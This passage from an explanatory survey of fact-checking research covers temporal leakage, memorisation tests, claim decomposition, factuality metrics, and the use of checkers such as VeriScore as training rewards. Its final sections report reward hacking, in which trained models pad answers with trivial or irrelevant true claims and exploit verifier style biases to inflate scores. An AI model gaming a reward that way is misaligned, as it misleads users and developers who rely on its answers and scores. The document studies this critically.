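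A verifier can also seem unaffected by leakage because it hardly uses its evidence. Lu and Setiawan trained small classifiers on Qwen's internal representations of AVeriTeC claims and evidence. The classifier trained on evidence with no date limit was a point less accurate than the one trained with the limit, so leakage appeared to do no harm. But the classifiers did slightly better still when given no evidence.

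### Does a model remember how the story ended?

Limiting evidence by date doesn't remove what a model learned in training. To look for memorised outcomes, Lu and Setiawan had Qwen3-14B judge 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence, then judge them again with names, places and dates replaced by placeholders. The share of supported claims that the model called true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because most of the claims were refuted ones and the model called more of those false.

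They attribute most of the fall to memory, since without the names the model can't retrieve what it learned about the events. But masking also makes many claims impossible to check. In one of their examples, "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" became a statement that some place had developed a new vaccine to fight some person, because the software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name. Reasoning couldn't show whether that is true. The model had to answer true or false, and "false" is a sensible guess for a vague claim from a fact-checking site.

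Lu and Setiawan anticipated this objection and ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model trained on text from no later than 2017. It can't have memorised events from 2020, so any fall in its recall would reflect only the lost information. Instead, its recall on supported claims rose from 0.39 to 0.69. But GPT-2-XL is a weak control, because even with the names in place it was only 60.6% accurate, less than the 67.9% it would have scored by always answering "false". A model that can't use the information in a claim is unlikely to do much worse when that information is removed.

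Their other check compares the effect of masking on true and false claims. They argue that if masking only made the model more inclined to say "false", its confidence that a claim was true should fall equally for both. Qwen's confidence fell by 0.28 on supported claims and by 0.09 on refuted ones, and Microsoft's phi-4 showed a similar difference. But Qwen already called most refuted claims false, so its confidence in them had less room to fall. The proportional drops are much closer. Masking reduced the share of supported claims that Qwen called true by 69%, from 42.1% to 13.1%, and the share of refuted claims by 59%, from 15.4% to 6.3%. A general shift towards "false" could produce most of that pattern.

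The experiment shows that the model's answers depend heavily on names, and the model probably remembers some of these events, but this doesn't show that its knowledge came from text written after the claim. For example, one of the supported claims was that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, which anyone following the news could have confirmed at the time. A better test would replace each name with another real one, so that the claim stayed checkable, or compare two versions of one model trained on text up to different dates.

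Telling a model to ignore what it learned about events after a cutoff date doesn't reliably work. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) instead trained models to do this, using forecasts about share prices, athletes' salaries and court cases. The model lists its evidence with dates, and a program counts the items from after the cutoff. An answer with n such items gets a reward of e^(−0.5n), which is 1 for none and 0.61 for one. Forecast quality affects the reward only when every answer in a batch for the same question is free of late items. Leakage of later information fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. However, the model supplies the dates and the program checks only that they are plausible, so some of the improvement could come from plausible but wrong dates.

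### Training on old claims and testing on new ones

Drift would remain a problem even if no test set leaked. The standard way to measure it is to compare a model's results on two splits of the same dataset. A random split mixes old and new claims in both the training and test sets, while a chronological split trains on older claims and tests on newer ones, as in real use.

*It's about Time* (2023) made this comparison on four standard collections of social-media rumours, in English and Chinese, and found that accuracy dropped substantially under chronological splits. Some of the drop may have little to do with time, because a random split can put posts about the same rumour in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (2023) adds a control, a backward split that trains on the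 newest rumours and tests on the oldest. If a model does badly in both directions, the likely cause is that the test rumours are unfamiliar, not that they are newer.

Names are one reason that old patterns stop working. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, studied posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network:

| Name in the post | Share fake, 2010–2017 | Share fake, 2018 |
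|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 3% of 29 posts | 67% of 144 posts |
| Lionel Messi | 0% of 8 | 89% of 95 |
| McDonald's | 54% of 24 | 100% of 53 |
| Hong Kong | 73% of 212 | 27% of 59 |

A classifier trained on the earlier posts would learn that news about Trump is nearly always real. This association is a dataset artefact, like "did not" in FEVER, but it reverses over time. Some of the early figures are based on very few posts, though the Hong Kong figure is not.

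Zhu and colleagues' remedy resembles the product of experts that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used on FEVER, except that the extra model took only the names in each post as input. The remedy raised macro F1 on later posts by 0.1 to 2.6 points across five classifiers and two datasets. BERT's score on Weibo, for example, rose from 76.0 to 77.1. In an earlier experiment they cite, switching to a chronological split lowered performance by about 10%, so correcting for names probably recovers only a small part of that loss.

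These classifiers mostly judged posts from their wording. A verifier that reads current evidence should be less affected by drift, and VitaminC's pairs of old and new Wikipedia sentences train that ability. A language model that relies on memory is more vulnerable, but recent tests give conflicting results on how much. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 70.1% accurate on claims from before 2024 and 48.7% on a later set. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), the same model did better on claims from after its training data ended (80.5%) than on earlier ones (72.6%).

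Two things may help explain the second result. As the study points out, a claim made after the cutoff may concern something that happened before it. The mix of true and false claims could also matter. Fact-checkers increasingly choose false claims to check, and Glockner and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked in 2021 were correct. Suppose a model correctly judges 90% of false claims and 50% of true ones. If the share of false claims rises from 70% to 90%, its accuracy rises from 78% to 86% even though the model hasn't changed. Neither comparison isolates the effect of missing knowledge, because the earlier and later claims differ in other ways.

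A model's cutoff is less definite than such comparisons imply. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, because developers add knowledge at different stages of training. The cutoff dates developers announced were sometimes wrong by months or even years. Smaller models declined questions about events after their cutoff less often, so they invented more answers.

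### Dating claims, evidence and verdicts

A dataset should give the date of each claim and, where it differs, the time the claim is about. Nobody can judge "Finland is not a member of NATO" without knowing its date. A language model's answer also needs a date when a verifier scores it, or the reward can penalise a correct statement about 2020 because a newer page contradicts it.

The safest record of evidence is a dated, saved copy of the page. A copy saved before the claim was made proves that the text already existed. El Lahib and colleagues recommend such frozen copies over filtered searches, though they did not test them. Whoever builds the collection must decide deliberately whether to include the pages' sidebars. The system should search the saved collection directly, because a live search engine would use present-day information to rank the old pages. A frozen collection also contains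 only what somebody thought to save, and it may hold no refutation of a new rumour, for the same reasons that counter-evidence is scarce in general.

Test claims should be more recent than training claims, and all versions of one rumour should stay on the same side of the split. AVeriTeC already separates its claims by date, with training claims ending in August 2020 and the newest test claims, from the 2024 competition, ending in August 2023. This prevents a classifier trained only on AVeriTeC's data from memorising the test outcomes, but a language model released in 2026 has probably been trained on text about events up to 2023 and beyond. Only claims from after the model's training ended can rule out memorised outcomes, and testers should leave a margin of several months because training cutoffs are uncertain.

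Verdicts need dates too. PolitiFact kept its withdrawn article online with a dated note explaining what had changed. A dataset could keep the old verdict on Yan's claim and add the new one, with a date for each. A test set for 2020 could then use the old verdict, while a verifier in use today could learn from the new one.

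## How is a long answer checked claim by claim?

A biography written by a language model may contain thirty or forty facts, some right and some wrong, so one verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. A verdict on each sentence is only a little better. Min, Krishna and colleagues found in *FActScore* (2023) that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information, so they split each answer into atomic claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) and VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, *VERISCORE*, 2024) keep this plan but change most of the steps.

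### A short biography, step by step

Suppose a model writes this about the physicist Marie Curie:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. Her courage inspires everyone who reads about her. She took over her husband Pierre's professorship in Paris, and he died in a street accident.

A language model first splits the text into claims. The opening sentence becomes two claims, one about the city and one about the year, so that the answer can still get credit for the city if the year is wrong. The sentence about prizes also becomes two claims. The last sentence becomes three: Pierre was her husband, she took over his professorship in Paris, and "he died in a street accident".

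That last claim can't be checked until someone replaces "he" with "Pierre Curie". AVeriTeC's annotators made such replacements by hand. FActScore has no separate step for this, and Song and colleagues found that it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography without naming the actor. SAFE adds a step to rewrite such claims. VeriScore gives its extractor up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so the extractor can include the name when it first writes the claim.

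Adding a name is not always enough to make a claim checkable on its own. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) discusses an answer about Canada that calls Elizabeth II queen of 15 "other" Commonwealth realms. Outside that answer, the claim has to be reworded to give either 16 realms or 15 besides Canada.

Rewriting claims can also hide mistakes. If an answer says Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912, the extractor may write the correct year, 1911, and the error would go unnoticed. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by instructing the extractor to copy claims word for word, but strict copying would leave pronouns such as "he" unresolved. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) instead tests whether each claim follows from the original text and whether missing context would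 change its verdict. For Claimify, the extractor it introduces, 99% of claims followed from the text.

Nobody can check the next sentence, about courage. Fact-checkers drop such statements, along with true but boring ones. Wang and colleagues keep the boring ones because they assume that people who ask a question want every factual claim in the answer to be right. FActScore would keep even the courage sentence and probably count it as unsupported. VeriScore extracts only claims that describe an event or a state, including any details of time or place needed to identify it. It extracted about two such claims per sentence from biographies written by GPT-4 and almost none from GPT-4's short stories.

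Retrieval and verdicts work much as they do in fact-checking. The verifier should accept every remaining claim except the one about the 1912 prize. Factual precision, the supported share of the extracted claims, is then 6/7, or 86%. If the sentence about courage had been kept and counted as an unsupported claim, precision would be 6/8, or 75%.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
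| Splitting | one piece of information per claim | FActScore's prompt with a short task description | claims keep the details that identify them |
| Making claims stand alone | no separate step | a rewriting step | during splitting, using nearby sentences |
| Dropping claims | none | a relevance check | extracts only verifiable claims |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | several Google searches | one Google search, up to ten results |
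| Final score | precision | precision and recall combined | precision and recall combined |

### What "unsupported" covers

FActScore, like FEVER, measures whether a chosen source supports each claim. Min and colleagues assume that support is never debatable, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this comes reasonably close to meeting those conditions.

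Even so, a low score can reflect either contradicted claims or a lack of evidence. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using Google results, which supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and left 135 unsettled. Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges them with the unsettled claims into one "unsupported" category. Most of the claims it counts against a model are therefore ones without enough evidence to settle them.

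Irrelevant claims can noticeably change a system's score. Freelancers who labelled biographies for Min and colleagues marked a claim irrelevant if it had nothing to do with the person or depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The published scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. These figures match the label counts only if irrelevant claims count as failures. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise the scores to about 49%, 65% and 85%. PerplexityAI gains the most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the question.

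### True parts, misleading whole

All three claims in the last sentence of the Curie biography are true, so the sentence gets a perfect score. But it reverses the order of events, which suggests that Curie replaced Pierre while he was alive. She took over his post because he died in 1906.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) builds a benchmark from texts like this, in which the individual claims are correct but the overall story is wrong. Such texts also arise by accident. Chiang (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that language models asked about an ambiguous name often combined true facts about different people into a single biography. Chiang's modified version of FActScore, designed to catch this error, scored four open models more than 10% lower than the original did.

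Longer claims would help preserve the connections between facts, but they are harder to check. Song and colleagues give the example that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without confirming that one solidified the other. VeriScore keeps such sentences whole, but search results rarely show whether they are true. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tries a compromise in which the verifier judges each atomic claim again with the full original claim in view.

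### Does splitting make verdicts more accurate?

Splitting a long answer into claims allows partial credit, which is a good reason to do it. It is less clear whether splitting a single complicated claim helps a verifier judge it. *MiniCheck* (2024) split each claim into two to four parts and accepted the claim only if the evidence supported every part. This barely changed GPT-4's results and made checking cost two to four times as much.

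Splitting a claim can make verification less accurate because the verifier has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts 90% of true statements and 30% of false ones, whatever their length, and its errors are independent. If a true claim is split into four parts, the verifier accepts all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If one of the four parts is false, it accepts all four 22% of the time (0.9³ × 0.3). Splitting therefore lowers the acceptance rate by 24 percentage points for true claims but only eight for false ones. Splitting helps only if the verifier is much more accurate on the short parts than on the whole claim.

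Splitting a claim into parts can make verification more accurate when each part has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised macro F1 by about 0.06 on a dataset with separate evidence for each part. Splitting made almost no difference on that dataset when every part was checked against the whole claim's evidence. On another dataset, poorly made parts lowered macro F1 by 0.07. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into questions made verification worse, mainly because some questions led the model away from the fact in dispute.

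Leaving claims whole is also risky, because verifiers sometimes accept a multipart claim on evidence for only some of its parts, as an error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) had already noted similarly mixed results in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, with some studies reporting gains from splitting claims and others reporting losses.

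The number of claims an answer is split into changes its factual precision score, even if every verdict is right. Suppose the extractor had split the claim about the chemistry prize into "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" and "Curie won it in 1912". The same biography would then have scored 7/8 instead of 6/7. That difference is small, but Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Two systems' scores are comparable only if the same extractor produced the claims.

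### Padding an answer with easy claims

A model can exploit this weakness. Adding 13 statements such as "Marie Curie was a person" to the biography would raise its precision from 6/7 to 19/20, or 95%, without correcting the date.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2 (then five years old) to write biographies full of trivial or repeated claims. The table gives factual precision before and after they applied their filter, also called CORE, to the claims.

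| Biographies | FActScore | With filter | SAFE | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-2 outscored an ordinary Mistral model by 28 points on FActScore with text that contained almost no information. In another test, Jiang and colleagues made about half of a biography's supported claims false and then added trivial sentences. Once they had added enough, the altered biography scored higher than the original.

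The filter gives each claim c a weight:

weight(c) = −log P(c | trivial facts)

The trivial facts are things that hold for nearly any subject, such as "this person exists". A claim that is 95% likely given those facts has a weight of 0.05, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. The filter then keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight, provided that no claim in the set implies another. It removes "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the answer also identifies him as the Command Module Pilot of Apollo 11.

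This filter works well against padding, but it also changes scores for honest answers. On medical questions, it lowered the SAFE score of ordinary Mistral answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of that drop may be a fair correction for obvious statements, but the filter relies on other models to judge which claims are obvious and which imply others, and those models make mistakes.

### Why recall is hard to define

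Precision also favors short answers, since one correct sentence scores 100%. Min and colleagues found that two families of open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had similar precision at the same size, although Vicuna's biographies contained about 51 claims each and Alpaca's about 17. FActScore leaves out questions a model declines to answer. Min and colleagues advise reporting the number of claims and the rate of refusals alongside the score.

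Recall should measure how much of the necessary content an answer includes. Annotators could list the required evidence for FEVER, but nobody has a list of everything a good answer to "Tell me about Marie Curie" must contain. *LongRecall* (2025) compares answers with a list of reference facts, which works once someone has decided which facts to include.

SAFE and VeriScore avoid the list by counting. If an answer has S supported claims out of C, and K is a target number, then

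P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, as in ordinary F1.

SAFE bases K on the length people prefer, according to *HalluLens* (2025). VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims extracted from the tested models' answers to each kind of question, which was 26 for biographies. With six supported claims, the Curie biography has a recall of 0.23 and an F1@K of 0.36. A biography with 30 supported claims and ten unsupported ones has a precision of only 0.75, but its F1@K is 0.86 because its recall is 1. Its S/K is 30/26, or 1.15, and the formula caps recall at 1.

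This "recall" can exceed 1 before it is capped, so it isn't a proportion. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), who built a faster VeriScore for training, object to the ratio partly for this reason in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* and report the number of supported claims instead. Reporting the count seems more honest because it doesn't present a length target as a measure of completeness.

The target K also depends on which models are compared. Adding newer, wordier ones raises the median, so an unchanged answer scores lower. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than extracted ones. If half the claims in typical biographies were unsupported, K would fall from 26 to about 13, and an answer with 13 supported claims out of 20 would score 0.79 instead of 0.57.

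Whatever the value of K, recall doesn't show whether an answer leaves out something important. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Adding thirty facts about her childhood would raise the recall but still leave that unexplained.

### How verifier errors distort the score

Let a be the share of true claims that a verifier accepts, b the share of false claims it accepts, and p the share of an answer's claims that are true. The expected score is

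s = a × p + b × (1 − p)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an answer that is 80% true scores 0.72 + 0.06 = 78%, and an answer that is 95% true scores 0.855 + 0.015 = 87%. The first score is two points too low and the second is eight points too low, so the 15-point difference in accuracy shrinks to nine.

Solving for p gives a correction:

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

This turns 78% back into (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%, and 87% into 95%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula also magnifies any error in s, by 1/0.6 or about 1.7 times here, and by more when a and b are closer together. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 with web pages accepted 74% of true claims and 38% of false ones, so the formula would magnify an error in s almost threefold.

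The bigger problem is that a and b, the shares of true and false claims the verifier accepts, vary with the model and the topic. Suppose a is usually 0.9 and b is usually 0.3. A model whose claims are 85% true then scores 81%. Another model's claims are only 80% true, but its mistakes are more plausible and the verifier accepts half of them, so it scores 82%. Correcting both scores with the usual a and b gives 85% and 87%, so the less accurate model still ranks higher. If searches about an obscure composer find so little that the verifier accepts only 70% of true claims, a biography that is 90% true scores 66%, and the same correction lowers that to 60%.

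Min and colleagues' own data show the rates changing from model to model:

| Model judged | Human score | ChatGPT as verifier | LLaMA-based verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

No single pair of rates a and b fits either verifier's scores. If the rates were fixed, each extra point of human score would add the same amount, a − b, to the automatic score, and never more than one point. From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, the human score rises by 15.8 points and the ChatGPT-based verifier's estimate by 17.5. From ChatGPT to PerplexityAI, the human score rises by 13.2 points and the estimate by only 7.2. The LLaMA-based verifier's estimate rises even less steadily, by 17.6 points and then 2.9.

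Both verifiers still rank the three models correctly. But the error of less than 2% that Min and colleagues report depends on picking a suitable verifier for each model, which requires human scores to compare against. A developer who wants to correct a new model's scores has to label a sample of its claims by hand, preferably for each kind of topic.

### Do the scores agree with people?

SAFE's developers claimed that language models could check facts at a "superhuman" level. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 facts and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements. If the sample is typical, only SAFE was right on about 21% of the facts, and only the raters were right on about 7%. The figures don't measure how often both were wrong.

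The article reports that some experts, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, questioned what "superhuman" meant here. The choice of raters is a good reason to question it. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE's developers evaluated it only on FActScore's biographies, whose labels came from freelancers working from English Wikipedia. SAFE could search all of Google, so if a freelancer followed the instructions and marked a true fact as unsupported because it was missing from Wikipedia, that would count as a human error.

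In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three people with access to the whole web checked 786 facts from biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict on only 70% of the facts, mainly because it relies on Wikipedia, which covers too little. A newer checker with web access matched it on 89%.

Raters' expertise and working conditions affect their accuracy. Song's doctoral research, summarised in UMass Amherst's *PhD Thesis Defense*, found that experts judged factuality more accurately than crowd workers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that its automated checker beat human annotators on long factual answers, and suggests that time limits and fatigue made the annotators less accurate. SAFE probably beat hurried freelancers, at far lower cost, but it wasn't compared with professional fact-checkers who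 had hours to spend on each claim.

VeriScore's validation has a similar weakness. Annotators were told to choose the list of claims with the least unverifiable content, and they preferred VeriScore's to SAFE's in 93% of 360 judgments. But to save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance check, the step meant to remove unsuitable claims. They had found that this check also discards verifiable claims, so including it might not have helped SAFE, but the 93% figure applies only to SAFE without the check.

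Factcheck-Bench was a harder test because its annotators, who ranged from master's students to professors, labelled every stage of the process. Its 94 ChatGPT answers, most of them chosen because they seemed likely to contain errors, contained 661 claims worth checking. The annotators found 159 false and couldn't decide whether another 30 were true. For a third of the claims, the automatically retrieved evidence wasn't enough, so they searched by hand. The best verifier, which used GPT-4 and Google, had an F1 of 0.79 on true claims but only 0.63 on false ones.

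Current models would surely do better than those of 2023, especially with worked examples in the prompt. When Seo and colleagues added such examples to SAFE's plain instruction, 11 of the 12 language models they tested improved.

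## What happens when the checker becomes the training reward?

When a checker such as FActScore or VeriScore supplies the training reward, the model learns to give answers that the checker scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Raising a reward without achieving what its designers wanted is called reward hacking. Factuality scores are vulnerable to it because padding a biography with trivial claims can raise its score. A model tries so many answers during training that some are likely to exploit such a weakness by chance.

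### Preference pairs

Developers first used checkers to prepare training data. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, describe an early example by Tian and colleagues, who had a model write several answers to a question, scored them with FActScore and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same question and minimises

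loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

p is the probability the model currently assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability it assigned before training, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than it was before training.

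FLAME (Lin et al., 2024) ranked answers by factual precision only when the instruction asked for facts. Before DPO, a model learns to imitate sample answers. For factual questions, FLAME used the model's own answers as samples instead of text from people, because imitating facts a model doesn't know can teach it to make things up.

The published biography scores suggest that most of FLAME's advantage came from this earlier stage. Ordinary imitation gave a FActScore of 44.7%, which ordinary DPO lowered to 42.3%. FLAME's version of imitation gave 49.5%, which its factuality-ranked DPO lowered to 47.9%. FLAME therefore finished 5.6 points ahead, but its DPO stage added to that lead only by lowering the score less than ordinary DPO did. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the models, they found the same pattern, with a lead of 2.6 points. They couldn't confirm that FLAME's answers were as helpful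 as those from ordinary training. The published FLAME model won 51.2% of comparisons with its ordinary counterpart and the rebuilt one won 37.7%, though the rebuild used some substitute components and a newer judge.

A drawback of this approach is that the pairs contain the mistakes the model made before training and are not updated as its mistakes change.

### Scoring answers as the model learns

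Online reinforcement learning avoids this by having the model write new answers throughout training and scoring them immediately. It aims to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the current model and π₀ the starting one. The second term is a penalty for leaving the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y that the current model writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the current model comes to favour answers the starting model would rarely have given. With a small β, the model is free to drift into any odd style the checker happens to like. A large β keeps it close to its old habits, including its old errors.

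Most of the factuality studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If three answers get rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. Underrating all the answers by the same amount wouldn't change these comparisons, so a checker's errors matter only when they affect some answers to a question more than others.

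### Meta's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues at Meta scored each answer with

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

where F is the number of supported claims out of T. W is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The three terms stand for precision, detail and relevance, and an answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The constant λ determines how many errors the reward will tolerate in exchange for detail. Compare an answer with nine supported claims out of ten and another with 40 out of 50, ignoring the relevance term:

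| Answer | Precision term | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 supported | 0.818 | 0.841 | 1.048 |
| 40 of 50 supported | 0.784 | 0.821 | 1.156 |

The short answer scores higher at λ = 0.01 and the long one at λ = 0.1, with the ranking switching at about 0.024. The long answer adds 31 supported claims and nine unsupported ones, and the formula can't establish whether the added supported claims justify the unsupported ones. When μ is 0.1, as in the main experiments, the judge's preference affects the score by more than the gap between these two answers at λ = 0.01.

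Even the precision term favours longer answers. An answer whose only claim is supported scores 1/2, while one with 50 claims, all supported, scores 50/51. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero, but as Amatya and colleagues point out, it also gives the model an incentive to add claims.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions that a larger model had written. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which was far too slow for this kind of training. Their version ran its steps in parallel and took less than five seconds, with 32 high-end GPUs checking claims. The table shows averages across six tests. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

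| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| all three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

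The model with the best precision, 74.5%, also had the worst win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could provide more information on immigration law. It then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore gives full credit for such a list because it checks whether each claim is correct, but not whether it is relevant to the question.

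The relevance term lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The main model, which reached 68.1% precision, was trained with only the precision and relevance terms. It therefore produced more supported claims without an explicit reward for detail, though the extra 1 in the denominator may have helped.

Most of the main model's advantage over DPO in win rate comes from what its reward measured rather than when the scoring took place. DPO reached 67.8% precision and a 37.8% win rate, but its training pairs were chosen for precision, with no relevance signal. A fairer comparison is with online training on precision alone, which was 1.9 points more precise than DPO and had a win rate 5.7 points higher.

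Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They did use different language models for the checker in training and the checker in the final test, which reduces the risk that the trained model learned one checker's quirks. But both checkers are versions of VeriScore, so neither checks whether claims are relevant. The win rate, which is judged by another language model, is the final test's only protection against irrelevant claims.

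### Do other teams see the same gains?

Amatya and colleagues retrained the same 8B model with Meta's reward, but for only about a tenth as many steps and with a less compute-intensive method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on other factual requests, while the number of supported claims fell. The team had predicted a small gain and doesn't treat the result as a refutation.

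They also compared five methods, including FLAME and Meta's, on a common set of tests. None clearly beat the untrained model. The only credible gain was 0.017 in F1@K, for Meta's reward on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer statistically significant when they raised the target K from 20 claims to 23.

In their analysis of reward hacking, they define filler as claims that are supported but irrelevant, and show that Meta's reward rises with the number of filler claims. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, their model said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. But filler appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, compared with up to 46% for the other methods that gave long answers. So the shortened training run doesn't seem to have taught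 the model to produce more filler, even though the reward gives credit for it.

*Only Say What You Know*, which proposes a competing method, also retrained models with a VeriScore reward. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0 out of 100 on F1@K, but the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, each lost about half a point. The gains may depend a good deal on the starting model.

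One older model, trained with FactAlign (2024), did improve in an independent test. FactAlign labels an answer good if its SAFE score is above the model's own average, and it also labels individual sentences. Amatya and colleagues compared the released model with the model it was trained from on 190 questions. Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per answer, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. When they trained a smaller model with this method themselves, it became slightly worse.

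### One contradiction and the reward is zero

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the score with a yes-or-no reward. Their method, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The verifier checks the whole answer at once, so the answer doesn't have to be split into claims, and padding it can't offset an error.

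This reward doesn't penalize claims that no document mentions, which protects true but obscure statements as well as inventions that nobody has refuted. The evidence comes from up to ten web pages per question, which the team collected before training by searching for a reference answer. If a model invents a court case unrelated to those pages, the verifier will probably find no contradiction.

The results suggest that this didn't become a habit. The final test counted unsupported claims as errors, and their share in Qwen3 8B's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 to 8.6), so the model had mostly dropped false ones. It also learned to answer "I don't know" to many short questions.

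A VeriScore reward lowered the error rate almost as much, to 40.6%, but made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore, but only to 53.9 with Binary RAR. The VeriScore version apparently lacked a relevance term like Meta's, which made a large difference in Meta's results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Binary RAR is better than Meta's full reward.

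Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. This rule must have helped keep Binary RAR's scores up, but it is unclear how it applied to the VeriScore model, which lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

The main weakness of a yes-or-no reward is that it favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and one with 50 claims only 8% of the time. False alarms by the verifier also make longer answers more likely to fail. Only the KL penalty counters this. When the team set its weight, β, to 0.001 in one experiment, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling β prevented this. The 8B model in the main results was trained with the lower value and didn't have this problem, so a safe setting for one model may not suit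 another.

The team also tested two variants of the design. When they rewarded the percentage of claims that nothing contradicted, the model drifted towards true but less relevant statements. When they had the same verifier rate factuality from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. A yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer gives the model less opportunity to do either.

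### Rewarding what the model already knows

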